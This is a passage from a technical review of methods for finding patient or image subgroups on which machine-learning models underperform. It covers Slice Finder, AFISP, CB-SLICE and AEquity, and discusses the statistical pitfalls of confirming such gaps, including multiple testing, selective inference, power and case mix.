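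While preparing the benchmark, the team noticed that the models did better than average on several of the groups labelled as failures, so they kept only the worst group in each setting. Methods scored on the benchmark before this change may have received credit for finding groups that weren't failures.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reverses the usual order by naming attributes before forming groups. A large language model that can read images proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole picture, then tags every image. The program measures the audited model on combinations of these tags. Adding a tag never makes a group larger, so once a combination has fewer than ten images, the program can skip every narrower version of it. This and other shortcuts made the search 510 times faster than testing every combination.

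This avoids the zebra problem, because "zebras with people" now includes every image with those two tags, whether or not the model got it right. Each group also comes with a description, so nobody has to guess it. Chen and colleagues report about 500 failing groups for CLIP. They also report drops in accuracy of up to 64.6% on groups that the program predicted without seeing examples in the validation data.

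Low accuracy by chance becomes the bigger worry. A model with 90% accuracy will make three or more mistakes on ten random images about 7% of the time. If a search covers 1,000 combinations with ten images each, around 70 would show an accuracy of 70% or lower even if the model had no real weakness in any of them.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) audits a network that first predicts concepts people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the answer from those concepts. The method clusters only the images the network got wrong, grouping them by the concepts that most affect its answers, and lists the concepts responsible for each cluster. The explanation therefore comes from the audited network itself. Domino takes its phrases from a separate network, and its explanation for one group of misclassified women was "man".

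The team tested the method on four sets of images with known failures, with five random seeds for each. These are the precision-at-10 scores for one of the two ways of training the network:

| Images | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Faces | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

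Konforti and colleagues think their method probably outperformed the others because it used only misclassified images. A fairer comparison would have given the other methods the same images. Using only misclassified images also makes the zebra problem as severe as possible, because the model's accuracy is then zero in every group.

The bird-image benchmark treats land birds photographed over water as a group the network gets wrong, but the network classified about 80% of them correctly. CB-SLICE traced some of the errors to size instead. About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" were water birds, so the network tended to misclassify medium-sized land birds. Size is a more useful explanation than the background alone, and an auditor could test it by measuring accuracy on all medium-sized land birds.

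The method also returned groups that matched no known failure, including one of handwritten threes that the network misclassified as twos. Auditors most want to find groups like these, but the team could judge them only by looking at examples. None of the four datasets is medical, and a hospital would need concept labels for its own X-rays before it could train such a network. If the concepts had not included chest drains, the method could not have identified them as the cause.

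## Audits without clustering: rules over named features and local estimates

Hospital records already contain many named attributes, such as diagnoses and the route of admission. An auditor can search combinations of these for groups on which the model performs poorly, without training a network to represent the patients. Each group has a definition, such as "patients with sepsis and anaemia", which another hospital can turn into a database query. Like the tagged groups in HiBug2, these groups also avoid the zebra problem.

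### Searching every combination

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present Slice Finder, a program that starts with groups defined by one attribute and adds further attributes one at a time. It reports a group S if the model's average loss (its error on whatever scale the auditor chooses) is significantly higher there than among the remaining patients R, and if the difference is large enough. The program measures the size of the difference by

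φ = √2 (L_S − L_R) / √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

where L is the average loss and σ² its variance. A value of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart. The second condition is necessary because even a trivial difference becomes significant in a large dataset. Once a group meets both conditions, the program doesn't divide it further. This keeps the definitions short, but a reported group can contain a smaller one in which the model does even worse.

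Chung and colleagues also tried k-means as a simple alternative. They planted failures by randomly changing labels in chosen groups, and the clusters matched those groups much less well than Slice Finder's results did. On two real datasets, of incomes and credit card fraud, the clusters had an average φ of about zero. The planted test favoured Slice Finder because the failures were defined by the same kind of rule that it searches for. Their stronger objection to clusters is that members of one cluster can still differ widely in their original attributes, so in practice somebody has to read through the cases to find out what they share.

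### Finding the worst-served fraction first

AFISP, the framework that Subbaswamy and colleagues used to audit a model of patient deterioration, first finds the subset of patients for whom the model performs worst, then looks for short rules that describe them. This avoids most of the search through combinations of features.

The first stage cannot simply pick the patients with the largest errors. If a model is 90% accurate, the worst tenth would then consist entirely of its mistakes, and its accuracy there would be zero whatever the cause. AFISP instead uses the expected loss given a set of features W that the auditor has chosen:

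μ(w) = E[loss | W = w]

Two patients with the same features W have the same expected loss μ(W), so the method treats them alike even if the model was right about one and wrong about the other. For a chosen fraction α, the worst subset consists of the patients with the highest μ(W).

A second machine-learning model estimates μ from the data. The method divides the patients into parts and estimates μ for each part from the others, so that a patient's own error doesn't influence the estimate. The auditor then repeats the calculation for different values of α and plots the audited model's performance in each worst subset. If the curve is nearly flat, the chosen features reveal no group in which the audited model performs poorly, a result that a Gaussian mixture cannot provide.

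*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) developed this first stage and tested it on a model that diagnoses sepsis. The paper estimated how the model's accuracy would change if doctors ordered a laboratory test for different patients, while demographics and the rate of sepsis stayed the same. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. In the first hospital's data, the 39% of patients on whom the model did worst also had a testing rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on them was about the same as its actual accuracy at the second hospital. The method therefore predicted a real loss of accuracy, but the two hospitals belonged to the same network and differed in exactly the way the researchers had chosen to study.

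### From the worst subset to short rules

The worst subset usually mixes several kinds of patient. To describe it, AFISP uses SIRUS, an algorithm that learns short rules, to distinguish patients inside the subset from those outside it. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (*SIRUS*, 2019) designed the algorithm because removing only 2–3% of the data can greatly change an ordinary decision tree.

SIRUS grows thousands of decision trees on random samples of the data. Each tree divides the cases by a series of yes/no questions, and each path through a tree gives a rule, such as "sepsis and anaemia". The algorithm then calculates how often each rule occurs:

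p(rule) = (number of trees containing the rule) / (number of trees)

It keeps the rules whose frequency exceeds a threshold p₀ and drops any that can be calculated exactly from more frequent ones. For numerical features, the trees can cut only at a few fixed points, usually the deciles. Without this restriction, one tree might cut at age 70.1 and another at 70.2, so no rule would recur.

Bénard and colleagues measure stability by comparing the lists of rules A and B from two samples:

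2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Identical lists score 1. The score provably approaches 1 as the samples grow, provided that p₀ doesn't exactly equal the true frequency of some rule. On data about 887 passengers of the *Titanic*, the algorithm produced seven rules for predicting survival, and runs on different parts of the data shared five or six on average. Those runs used mostly the same passengers, so rule lists from separate samples would probably agree less.

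As with k-means, a stable cut doesn't necessarily mark a natural division. One *Titanic* rule separates fares below £10.50 from higher ones only because £10.50 was a decile. But a rule has an advantage over a cluster even when the list of rules changes between runs. If "sepsis and anaemia" drops off the list, an auditor can still find exactly the same patients and measure the model's performance on them.

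### The hospital deterioration audit

The audited model predicts which hospital patients will die or need intensive care. Subbaswamy and colleagues built it as their own version of a system that other hospitals already use, so their results don't apply to the original system. They trained it on one hospital's patients and tested it on 60,998 admissions to five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. To define possible groups, they chose 91 features, including more than 80 illnesses, age, sex, and the circumstances of admission.

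The model's AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5% of patients. As a minimum standard, the researchers took the AUC of a simpler model, 0.944. The model fell below this in the worst 10%, so they used that subset to learn the rules, allowing up to three features in each. They kept a rule if the AUC in its group was significantly below 0.944 and the expected loss was sufficiently high. Thirteen rules remained:

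| Rule | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 562 |
| Nonspecific lung disease and low blood oxygen | 0.82 (0.77–0.86) | 310 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) | 306 |
| Sepsis and anaemia | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) | 606 |
| Acute respiratory failure, no bronchitis | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 1,095 |
| Nonspecific lung disease and low blood oxygen | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 1,468 |
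| Acute respiratory failure | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 1,137 |
| Sepsis | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) | 1,361 |
| Low blood oxygen | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) | 1,587 |
| Nonspecific lung disease, not admitted through the emergency department | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 468 |
| Nonspecific lung disease, no infection | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) | 422 |
| From a nursing facility, admitted through the emergency department | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) | 2,196 |
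| From a nursing facility | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) | 3,035 |

The list contains fewer than 13 separate findings. The rule about lung disease and low blood oxygen appears twice, with different numbers of patients, so at least one entry must be wrong. Excluding patients with bronchitis removes only 42 of the 1,137 patients with acute respiratory failure and leaves the AUC unchanged. All patients who came from a nursing facility through the emergency department are also in the broader nursing-facility group. SIRUS doesn't remove such overlaps, because the respiratory-failure rule alone doesn't determine who had bronchitis.

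Combining attributes is more informative in other cases. The AUC was 0.91 for all patients with sepsis but 0.85 for those who also had anaemia. An audit of one attribute at a time would have found the sepsis group but missed how much worse the model did for the patients in it who also had anaemia.

### What the low AUCs can and cannot establish

The researchers learned the rules and measured the AUCs on the same 60,998 admissions. They estimated each patient's expected loss from other patients, so the model's error on one patient could not put that patient in the worst subset. But if the model did badly by chance on anaemic patients in most of the data, the method could still produce a rule about anaemia, and the final AUC would include the same cases. Chance is very unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.81, but it might explain why a group at 0.93 fell below the standard of 0.944.

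The reported significance tests don't establish whether the smaller gaps are real. The paper gives p-values below 0.0001 for all 13 groups, but the confidence interval for patients with lung disease and no infection extends to 0.95. An interval that includes 0.944 is incompatible with such a small p-value. The researchers calculated the AUC in 100 random resamples of each group and may have treated these as 100 independent measurements, which would make the uncertainty look ten times smaller than it is.

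*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) introduces utrees, a method that divides patients step by step by their recorded features. Model performance in the resulting groups correlated highly between the data used to find them and a separate test set of patients. Most groups needed three or more features to define them, and the choice of performance metric changed which groups appeared.

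A low AUC may also be due more to the patients than to the model, as in the chest X-ray audit, because patients who all have acute respiratory failure are more alike than hospital patients in general. The first stage of AFISP has a related bias. Even a model that predicted everyone's risk exactly would be wrong about half the patients with a 50% risk of deteriorating and only 1% of those with a 1% risk, so a search for high expected loss tends to find very ill patients. The comparison suggested for the X-ray model, between patients with the same predicted score, would help here too. The utrees study compared predicted with actual risk and found groups in which more patients had the outcome than the models predicted.

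Subbaswamy and colleagues instead tested whether more data would help. They retrained the model with additional patients who had both anaemia and lung disease, taken from the other hospitals' training records. Performance improved in the group and overall, which fits the argument from the UK Biobank audit that a repair should add information. With 2,000 training patients from the group, the AUC only reached the level of many other groups in the table, all of which fell below the standard, though the researchers describe the gap as largely fixable. Part of the gain may have come from training on patients from more hospitals. Adding the same number of other patients from those hospitals would have separated the two effects.

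### Comparison with the exhaustive search

Slice Finder searched 34,716 groups defined by one or two features and reported 748 with poor performance. According to the paper, these included all 13 of AFISP's groups, but that can't be quite right, because Slice Finder's minimum group size was set to 400 and one AFISP group has 306 patients. Most of the 748 were similar to at least one of the 13. The shorter list is easier for a clinician to review, but a hospital concerned with safety might want to see all 748.

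To test how often each method finds a known failure, the team simulated patients with ten yes/no features. In a group defined by two of these features, which covered a quarter of the patients, they flipped each label with probability one half. The team reports that over 50 trials, Slice Finder found the group 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.073).

Neither percentage is possible in 50 trials, since each trial counts for 2%. Both are midpoints of confidence intervals, and the paper's formula shifts those midpoints towards 50%. Working backwards gives 49 successes for Slice Finder (98%) and 43 for AFISP (86%). The same significance test on these counts gives p = 0.03, and an exact test gives about 0.06. So the evidence that AFISP misses more failures is somewhat stronger than the paper suggests.

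The simulated failure was also much easier to find than those in the hospital, where the largest group contained about 5% of patients. AFISP's advantage over Slice Finder is speed. In the team's tests with 25 to 5,000 features, Slice Finder's running time rose much more steeply with the number of features. The AFISP software is public, so hospitals can run the first stage on their own models.

### Estimating performance around each patient

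Another alternative keeps the learned representation but doesn't divide it into groups. In the worked example, where illness severity ranged from 0 to 1, two runs put a patient at 0.60 in different groups. An auditor could instead estimate the error rate among that patient's nearest neighbours, which would be about 17% in both runs because stretching the scale leaves nearly the same people nearby. The auditor then doesn't have to assume that distinct groups exist.

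*Contrasting Global and Patient-Specific Regression Models via a Neural Network Representation* (Behrens, Stolz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the relation between patients' measurements and their health. The 217 patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways. An autoencoder compressed 76 measurements, mainly of lung function, to four numbers, which the researchers used to predict a questionnaire score from 0 to 100 that measures how much the disease impairs a patient's life.

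They fitted one ordinary regression to all 173 training patients, the global model, and a separate regression for each patient i. The separate regression gives another patient j the weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(−½ (dᵢⱼ / dᵢ)²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two patients in the latent space and dᵢ is the distance from patient i to roughly the 18th nearest neighbour. A patient at that distance counts 61% as much as patient i, and one twice as far away counts 14%. The local regression therefore describes how the four numbers relate to the score among similar patients.

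The autoencoder's training loss also included a term for how well the local regressions fitted the score. With this term, the four numbers in the latent space explained 40% of the variation in the score, on average over 15 random seeds, compared with 15% for an ordinary autoencoder of the same design. But an ordinary regression on selected original measurements explained up to 59%, so some patients whom the global model fits badly may need only a better global model, not a personal one.

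### What the flagging rule guarantees

The researchers flag a patient if a local coefficient falls outside the 95% confidence interval of the corresponding global coefficient. For the second latent number, which mostly reflects how much air a patient can breathe out, the global coefficient was 0.38, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.49. They would flag a patient with a local coefficient of 0.50 but not one with 0.48.

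A flag means only that the local estimate differs from the global one by more than the uncertainty of the global estimate. More than 5% of ordinary patients may be flagged, because the global interval describes uncertainty about an average, not the spread of individual coefficients. The rule also ignores uncertainty in the local estimate. If the local coefficient of 0.50 had an interval from 0.30 to 0.70, it would be consistent with the global value.

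More data would not solve this problem. With 100 times as many patients, the global interval would be about ten times narrower, and the rule would flag differences too small to matter. The rule can also miss a real difference in a small group, because each local regression averages over many neighbours, who can include patients outside the group. Behrens and colleagues call the rule a heuristic for exploration and say that a formal test would have to account for the uncertainty of each patient's coefficients.

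Flagged patients who depart from the global model in the same direction, on the same latent number, form what the paper calls a subgroup. The researchers describe two:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 30 | 20 |
| Typical features | Lower weight, higher lung capacity | Higher airflow, better gas exchange |
| Error of the global model | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Error of the local models | 0.73 | 0.83 |
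| Reduction for patients outside the group | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The errors are in standard deviations of the questionnaire score, so the local models improved predictions by about two points in the first group and three in the second. Some improvement was inevitable, because these results are for training patients and each patient's own score had the largest weight in that patient's local regression. A larger improvement in the flagged groups is also unsurprising, since the researchers flagged the patients whose local models differed most from the global one.

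The 44 test patients add little evidence. Six fitted each group, and their average characteristics resembled those of the training patients. The researchers report that the relations defining each group remained significant after they added the test patients, but adding six people to a group of 30 or 20 could hardly have changed that.

The check on random seeds is more informative. The researchers ranked patients in each of 15 runs by how far they departed from the global model, then calculated how much each patient's rank varied. The average standard deviation was about 10 places in the first group and 5 in the second, compared with about 50 if the ranks of the 173 patients were random. Across all patients, the standard deviation for the second latent number was 26 places with the new method and 45, which is close to random, with an ordinary autoencoder. Training the representation on the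 outcome made it considerably more stable, which is promising given how much retrained autoencoders differed in the atrial fibrillation study.

### Using an autoencoder to compare named groups

With AEquity, a method from 2025, the auditor starts with named groups and uses an autoencoder to measure how hard each group's data are to learn. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues train an autoencoder on samples of increasing size from each group and record its reconstruction loss. They estimate how large a sample the network needs from the shape of the resulting curve, and report the base-2 logarithm of that number. A difference of 1 between two groups means the network needs twice as much data for one as for the other.

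The researchers tested AEquity on a known problem in American healthcare. Some programmes had used predicted medical costs to decide who needed extra help, which underestimated the needs of Black patients. The cost predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients, so an audit of accuracy by race would have found no gap. With 1,024 patients, AEquity gave a difference of 0.47 between Black and White patients whom the cost measure classified as high-risk, which means one group needed about 39% more data than the other. When the researchers used the number of active chronic illnesses instead of costs, the difference was no longer significant.

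This result matters for every audit described so far, because a performance gap is informative only if the model predicts the right thing. An auditor who clustered these patients and measured errors in predicted cost might find nothing wrong. But AEquity can't prove that a target is fair, because two groups could be equally easy to learn even though one was much sicker. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify the cause of a difference if the data contain no information about that cause.

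### Rules that travel and groups that reach further

Anyone with the relevant records can check a rule. A second hospital could look up its patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, calculate the same model's AUC for them, and confirm or reject the finding without AFISP. Diagnostic coding varies between hospitals, so the same rule may select somewhat different patients, but a clinician can investigate that difference. To test a group from a latent space, the hospital would need the trained encoder, the fitted clusters and all the original inputs, which for the COPD patients are 76 measurements.

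A rule can use only features that someone recorded, which is why Bissoto and colleagues look for groups in the images instead. If AFISP had audited the pneumothorax model using age, sex and scanner view, it could not have produced a rule about chest drains. Neither approach can find a failure in patients who are missing from the test data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that does badly on patients with HIV, which an audit would miss if the test data included few or none of them.

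An auditor could add the latent numbers to the features that SIRUS searches. The rules might then capture unrecorded differences between patients, but a rule such as "third latent number above 1.2" would be as hard to interpret as a cluster, and retraining the autoencoder would change its meaning.

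## Confirming a performance gap in a group that was searched for

Suppose a hospital uses a model that is right for 90% of its patients. An auditor trains an autoencoder on the records and divides 10,000 patients into 50 groups of 200. The model does worst in group 31, where it is right for 166 patients, or 83%. The auditor noticed this group only because it had the lowest accuracy of the 50, so the seven-point gap is harder to trust than the same gap in a group she had chosen in advance.

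### How bad the worst group looks by chance

Assume first that the model's true accuracy is 90% in every group. The measured accuracies will still vary, because some groups happen to contain more of the patients it gets wrong. With 200 patients, the standard deviation is

σ = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. A group picked at random would show 83% or less about once in 600 tries. But the auditor had 50 tries, so the chance that at least one group looks this bad is 1 − (1 − 1/600)⁵⁰, or about 8%.

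For K groups of equal size, the expected distance between the best and the worst is approximately

σ ∫ [1 − Φ(x)^K − (1 − Φ(x))^K] dx

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The chance that all K results fall below x is Φ(x)^K, and the chance that they all fall above it is (1 − Φ(x))^K. The bracket is therefore the chance that x lies between the worst result and the best, and adding it up over every x gives the average distance. The worst group lies, on average, half that distance below 90%.

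| Groups of 200 patients | Expected accuracy of the worst | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.8% | 2.4 points |
| 15 | 86.3% | 7.4 points |
| 50 | 85.2% | 9.5 points |

A model with no weak spots would appear to have a gap of about 7 points in an audit with 15 groups and about 2 points in an audit with two. An auditor who finds a gap of 8 points between clusters and 3 points between men and women therefore has not shown that the clusters reveal more. The comparison is even less fair if both audits use the same 10,000 patients, because the two groups would have 5,000 members each and chance would produce a gap of only half a point.

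Chance contributes less to a performance gap when the groups are large. The 15 X-ray groups that Bissoto and colleagues found averaged nearly 1,500 films. If every group had been that size, chance would account for about 3 points of the 31-point gap between the best and worst groups.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that many of the usual summaries of performance gaps are too high on average, including the best-to-worst gap. They recommend the variance between groups, because its error has a simple form:

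expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

The auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. Suppose her 50 accuracies have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which is a variance of 9.0. Sampling contributes 2.1², or about 4.5, which leaves 4.5 for real differences. If the true accuracies follow a bell curve, about half of any group's distance from the average is likely to be real. She should expect the gap in group 31 to shrink from 7 points to about 3.5 in new patients.

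A bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, does not remove this error. Resampling adds a second source of noise, so the interval can lie too high and miss the true value. Lum and colleagues correct for both sources. In a public dataset on incomes, differences between groups were significant under the uncorrected methods but not under the corrected one.

### Measuring the gap in unused patients

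The auditor now needs patients who played no part in finding the group. She first freezes everything that decides who belongs to it: the encoder's weights, the values used to scale each measurement, and the centres, widths and weights of the mixture. Retraining the autoencoder would probably produce different groups, as the low adjusted Rand indices in the atrial fibrillation study suggest, so she would no longer be testing group 31. The frozen rule also must not use a new patient's true outcome, or it could again place patients the model gets wrong in the same group.

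Suppose she has 20,000 unused patients, and the rule puts 400 of them in group 31. The model is right for 344, or 86%. The gap has shrunk to 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 7.4. If the true accuracy were 90%, an accuracy this low would occur in about 0.7% of samples.

That calculation is valid because she named the group beforehand. If the model worked equally well for 50 groups of 400 patients each, the worst group would still be expected to show about 86.5% by chance, so if she had instead searched the new data for the worst group and found one at 86%, she would have learned almost nothing.

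The data has to be split by patient, not by scan, because many patients have several scans and a group could seem to replicate because the same people appear on both sides. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) used one collection of 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 people, about three each, and kept all of a person's X-rays in the same part of the split.

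Repeated scans also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If each person contributes m scans, and the model's errors on scans of the same person have a correlation of ρ, then n scans carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

scans of different people. With three scans each and a correlation of 0.5, the 400 cases in group 31 would count as 200. The confidence interval would then run from −0.8 to 8.8 points, and the gap would no longer be clearly different from zero.

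### Testing several groups at once

An auditor who tests more than one group has to correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by that number. If she tested all 50 groups in the new data, the p-value of 0.007 for group 31 would become 0.35. It is therefore better to choose two or three groups using the first half of the data and test only those.

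A less strict standard limits the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the rate at or below 10% among 50 groups, it finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.10 × k/50 and flags every group up to that rank. Even with the lowest p-value, group 31 would be flagged only if at least three other groups also had fairly low ones.

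Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, prove that this procedure works in large samples when no two groups overlap and the auditor knows the comparison value in advance. Clusters meet the first condition, because each patient belongs to only one. When there are very many possible groups, they recommend using half of the data to choose a short list and the other half to decide which groups on it to flag. They applied the procedure to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, and found that COMPAS wrongly labels young people as high-risk unusually often. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

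They also offer a stronger guarantee, a set of bounds that all hold at once. The auditor can then look at every group, pick whichever seems worst, and still rely on its bound. Write ε̂(G) for the measured gap in group G, meaning its error rate minus the comparison value. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement.
2. In each group, compute how far the gap in the resample lies above ε̂(G), divided by a scale that depends on the group's size.
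3. Record the largest of these values over all the groups.
4. Repeat several hundred times and take the value t* that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.

The lower bound for each group is ε̂(G) minus t* times that group's scale. Because t* comes from the largest deviation among all groups, it already accounts for the search. Without the scale, small groups would determine the margin for every group because their estimates vary so much. The scale has a minimum value for groups below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, because their variation is hard to estimate.

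For 50 groups of 400 patients, the margin would be roughly 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 for one group named in advance. The lower bound on the gap in group 31 would then be −0.6 points, too low to confirm a gap, while the margin for a single group named in advance gives a lower bound of 1.5. The guarantee also needs a reasonably large sample. In simulations by Cherian and Candès, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 or 200 cases, and in about 88% to 91% with 1,600.

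### Testing the clusters themselves

An auditor will also want to know how the patients in group 31 differ from the rest. As in the UK Biobank audit, she can't use an ordinary significance test to find out, because the algorithm formed the clusters so that patients in different clusters would differ. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, show how misleading such a test can be.

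Their clearest example uses 600 blood cells of a single type, memory T cells. Hierarchical clustering divided them into three clusters. A standard test for a difference in average gene activity gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, although the cells have no known subtypes.

Splitting the data does not solve this problem. Suppose the auditor divides half of the patients into "mild" and "severe" groups at 0.50 on the severity scale, then applies the same cutoff to the other half. The "severe" patients in the second half will be more severely ill than the "mild" ones because she sorted them by severity. A test will confirm this difference in every new sample, but that is not evidence that severe illness is a separate condition.

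Gao and colleagues instead consider only datasets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters, and calculate how often the averages would differ this much if the true averages were equal. For the T cells, the p-values rose to 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they mixed three real cell types, the corrected p-values were still below 10⁻²⁷. But the test can miss real differences. In penguin measurements, it gave p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters that contained different species. It also assumes that the measurements follow a bell curve of known width, and the researchers had to estimate that width. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the approach to one measurement at a time, such as age, and covers k-means.

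The test of the model's accuracy in group 31 does not have this problem, because the clustering did not use the model's errors. Splitting the data therefore works for the performance gap, even though it fails for the features that define the clusters.

But a confirmed gap does not show that the group has natural borders. In the severity example, new patients would confirm a 10-point gap wherever the auditor drew the border. To find out whether group 31 is separate from its neighbours, the auditor needs a different test, such as comparing her data with data from a single cloud, as Dinga and colleagues did for depression. She doesn't need this test if she only wants to know which patients need extra checks.

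### When a group is too small to test

If the new sample had shown no significant gap, the auditor would have had to decide whether the model served the group well or the sample was too small to tell. With 400 patients from group 31, she had about a 73% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points. For an 80% chance, she would need about 480. Because the group makes up 2% of all patients, the audit would have to include about 24,000 patients.

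Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, examined this problem as part of a wider stress test of clinical audits. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, trained models on them, and compared groups defined by 15 recorded attributes such as income, race and age. They built the disparities into the data, so they knew what a correct audit should find. Their results describe how audits behave under those conditions but don't measure the size of gaps in real hospitals.

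They measured the gap between two groups by the difference in sensitivity or in false positive rate, whichever was larger. Only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity, so the number of them in the smallest group, n⁺, limits what the audit can detect:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / n⁺)

The 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, and 0.30 is an assumed rate of positive answers. When the researchers divided patients by age, the smallest group had about 30 people with the disease, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps above 33 points. The measured gap was 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, so the audit does not show whether the models treated all ages alike.

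By this formula, 12 of the 15 attributes had a measured gap smaller than the audit could reliably detect. The formula probably overstates the gap an audit needs, because ten of those 12 attributes still had significant gaps in at least 11 of the 16 diseases. It is based only on the smallest group, and the significance tests pooled patients from three simulated cohorts. Even so, the ratio of the measured gap to the detectable one predicted which attributes would reach significance better than the measured gap alone did (rank correlation of 0.78, against 0.56).

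The largest gap, 70 points, appeared when Roy and colleagues combined race with insurance. That made 14 groups, and the smallest had an average of three patients with the disease. With three patients, the measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a large gap between the best and worst groups is almost inevitable. The researchers had not planned to test these combinations and do not count the gap as a finding.

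They recommend that auditors print the smallest detectable gap beside each result. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which looks for patient groups where different prediction models may disagree, similarly recommends that auditors report an audit's statistical power and how they corrected for multiple tests. It adds that a flagged group does not by itself prove a model biased or unsafe.

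### Whether the gap is the model's fault

The auditor now has good evidence that the model is less accurate in group 31. The group may simply contain harder cases. Suppose doctors who have not seen the model's answers sort patients into clear and borderline cases:

| | Clear cases | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, borderline | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital | 75% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
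| Group 31 | 55% | 95% | 75% | 86% |

On cases of equal difficulty, the model does as well in group 31 as in other patients. The whole 4-point gap comes from the group's larger share of borderline cases. Epidemiologists call such differences in the make-up of groups case mix.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* turns this idea into a general method. The auditor chooses a control variable V, such as difficulty or age, and gives every patient in the hospital a weight proportional to P(group | V), the probability that a patient with that value of V belongs to the group. The weighted hospital then has the same mix as the group, and the auditor calculates

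T = (accuracy in the group) − (weighted accuracy in the whole hospital)

Here T is 86% − 86%, or zero. A value clearly below zero would mean the model does worse in group 31 than the group's mix of cases explains.

However, a T of zero doesn't rule out faults in the model. If the developers left out a blood test that would settle most borderline cases, the model would be needlessly inaccurate on those cases in every group, and T would still be zero. According to the paper, the method cannot distinguish errors caused by a badly fitted model from those that even the best model would make.

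Discovered groups pose a further problem because the frozen rule assigns patients to group 31 from their records. If V included everything in the record, P(group | V) would be 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The weighted hospital would then consist of group 31 alone, and T would be zero whatever the model did. The auditor therefore has to choose a few control variables and justify them, ideally before she sees the result. The choice matters in real data too. The paper found that, in American census records, people's other recorded characteristics explained much of the difference in performance between racial groups for a model that predicts income, but generally not for one that predicts enrolment in public health insurance.

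Glocker and colleagues made a similar comparison for chest X-rays. Earlier research had reported that models trained on two large collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, were more likely to classify ill patients as healthy if the patients were Black. In CheXpert, the Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and fewer of them had pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The team resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equal in number and similar in age and in how common each condition was.

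| | White, original | Black, original | White, matched | Black, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients declared healthy, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Ill patients declared healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusions detected, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Pleural effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

The first disparity disappeared in CheXpert and nearly disappeared in MIMIC-CXR, so the mix of patients explains most of it, but the second hardly changed. In MIMIC-CXR, the model also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients and ranked them about as accurately as it ranked White patients, so a lower threshold for a positive answer might close that gap. In CheXpert, the model also ranked Black patients slightly less accurately.

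A matched comparison helps to find the cause of a gap, but a hospital's patients are not matched. In MIMIC-CXR, the model still wrongly cleared 25% of ill Black patients, and those patients need protection whatever the cause. Matching also can't correct wrong labels. Glocker and colleagues point out that if doctors had systematically missed a disease in one group, someone would have to review the films again.

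A diagnostic for the cause of a performance gap can give a falsely reassuring result if it checks the wrong measurements. Roy and colleagues tested one designed to distinguish gaps caused by a model's reliance on misleading measurements from gaps caused by wrong labels. It was right in all 144 simulated cases when they specified the relevant measurements. When they specified unrelated ones, it failed in all 48 cases where the model relied on misleading measurements. It reported no meaningful disparity in 36 of them and attributed the gap to wrong labels in the other 12, with no sign of an error.

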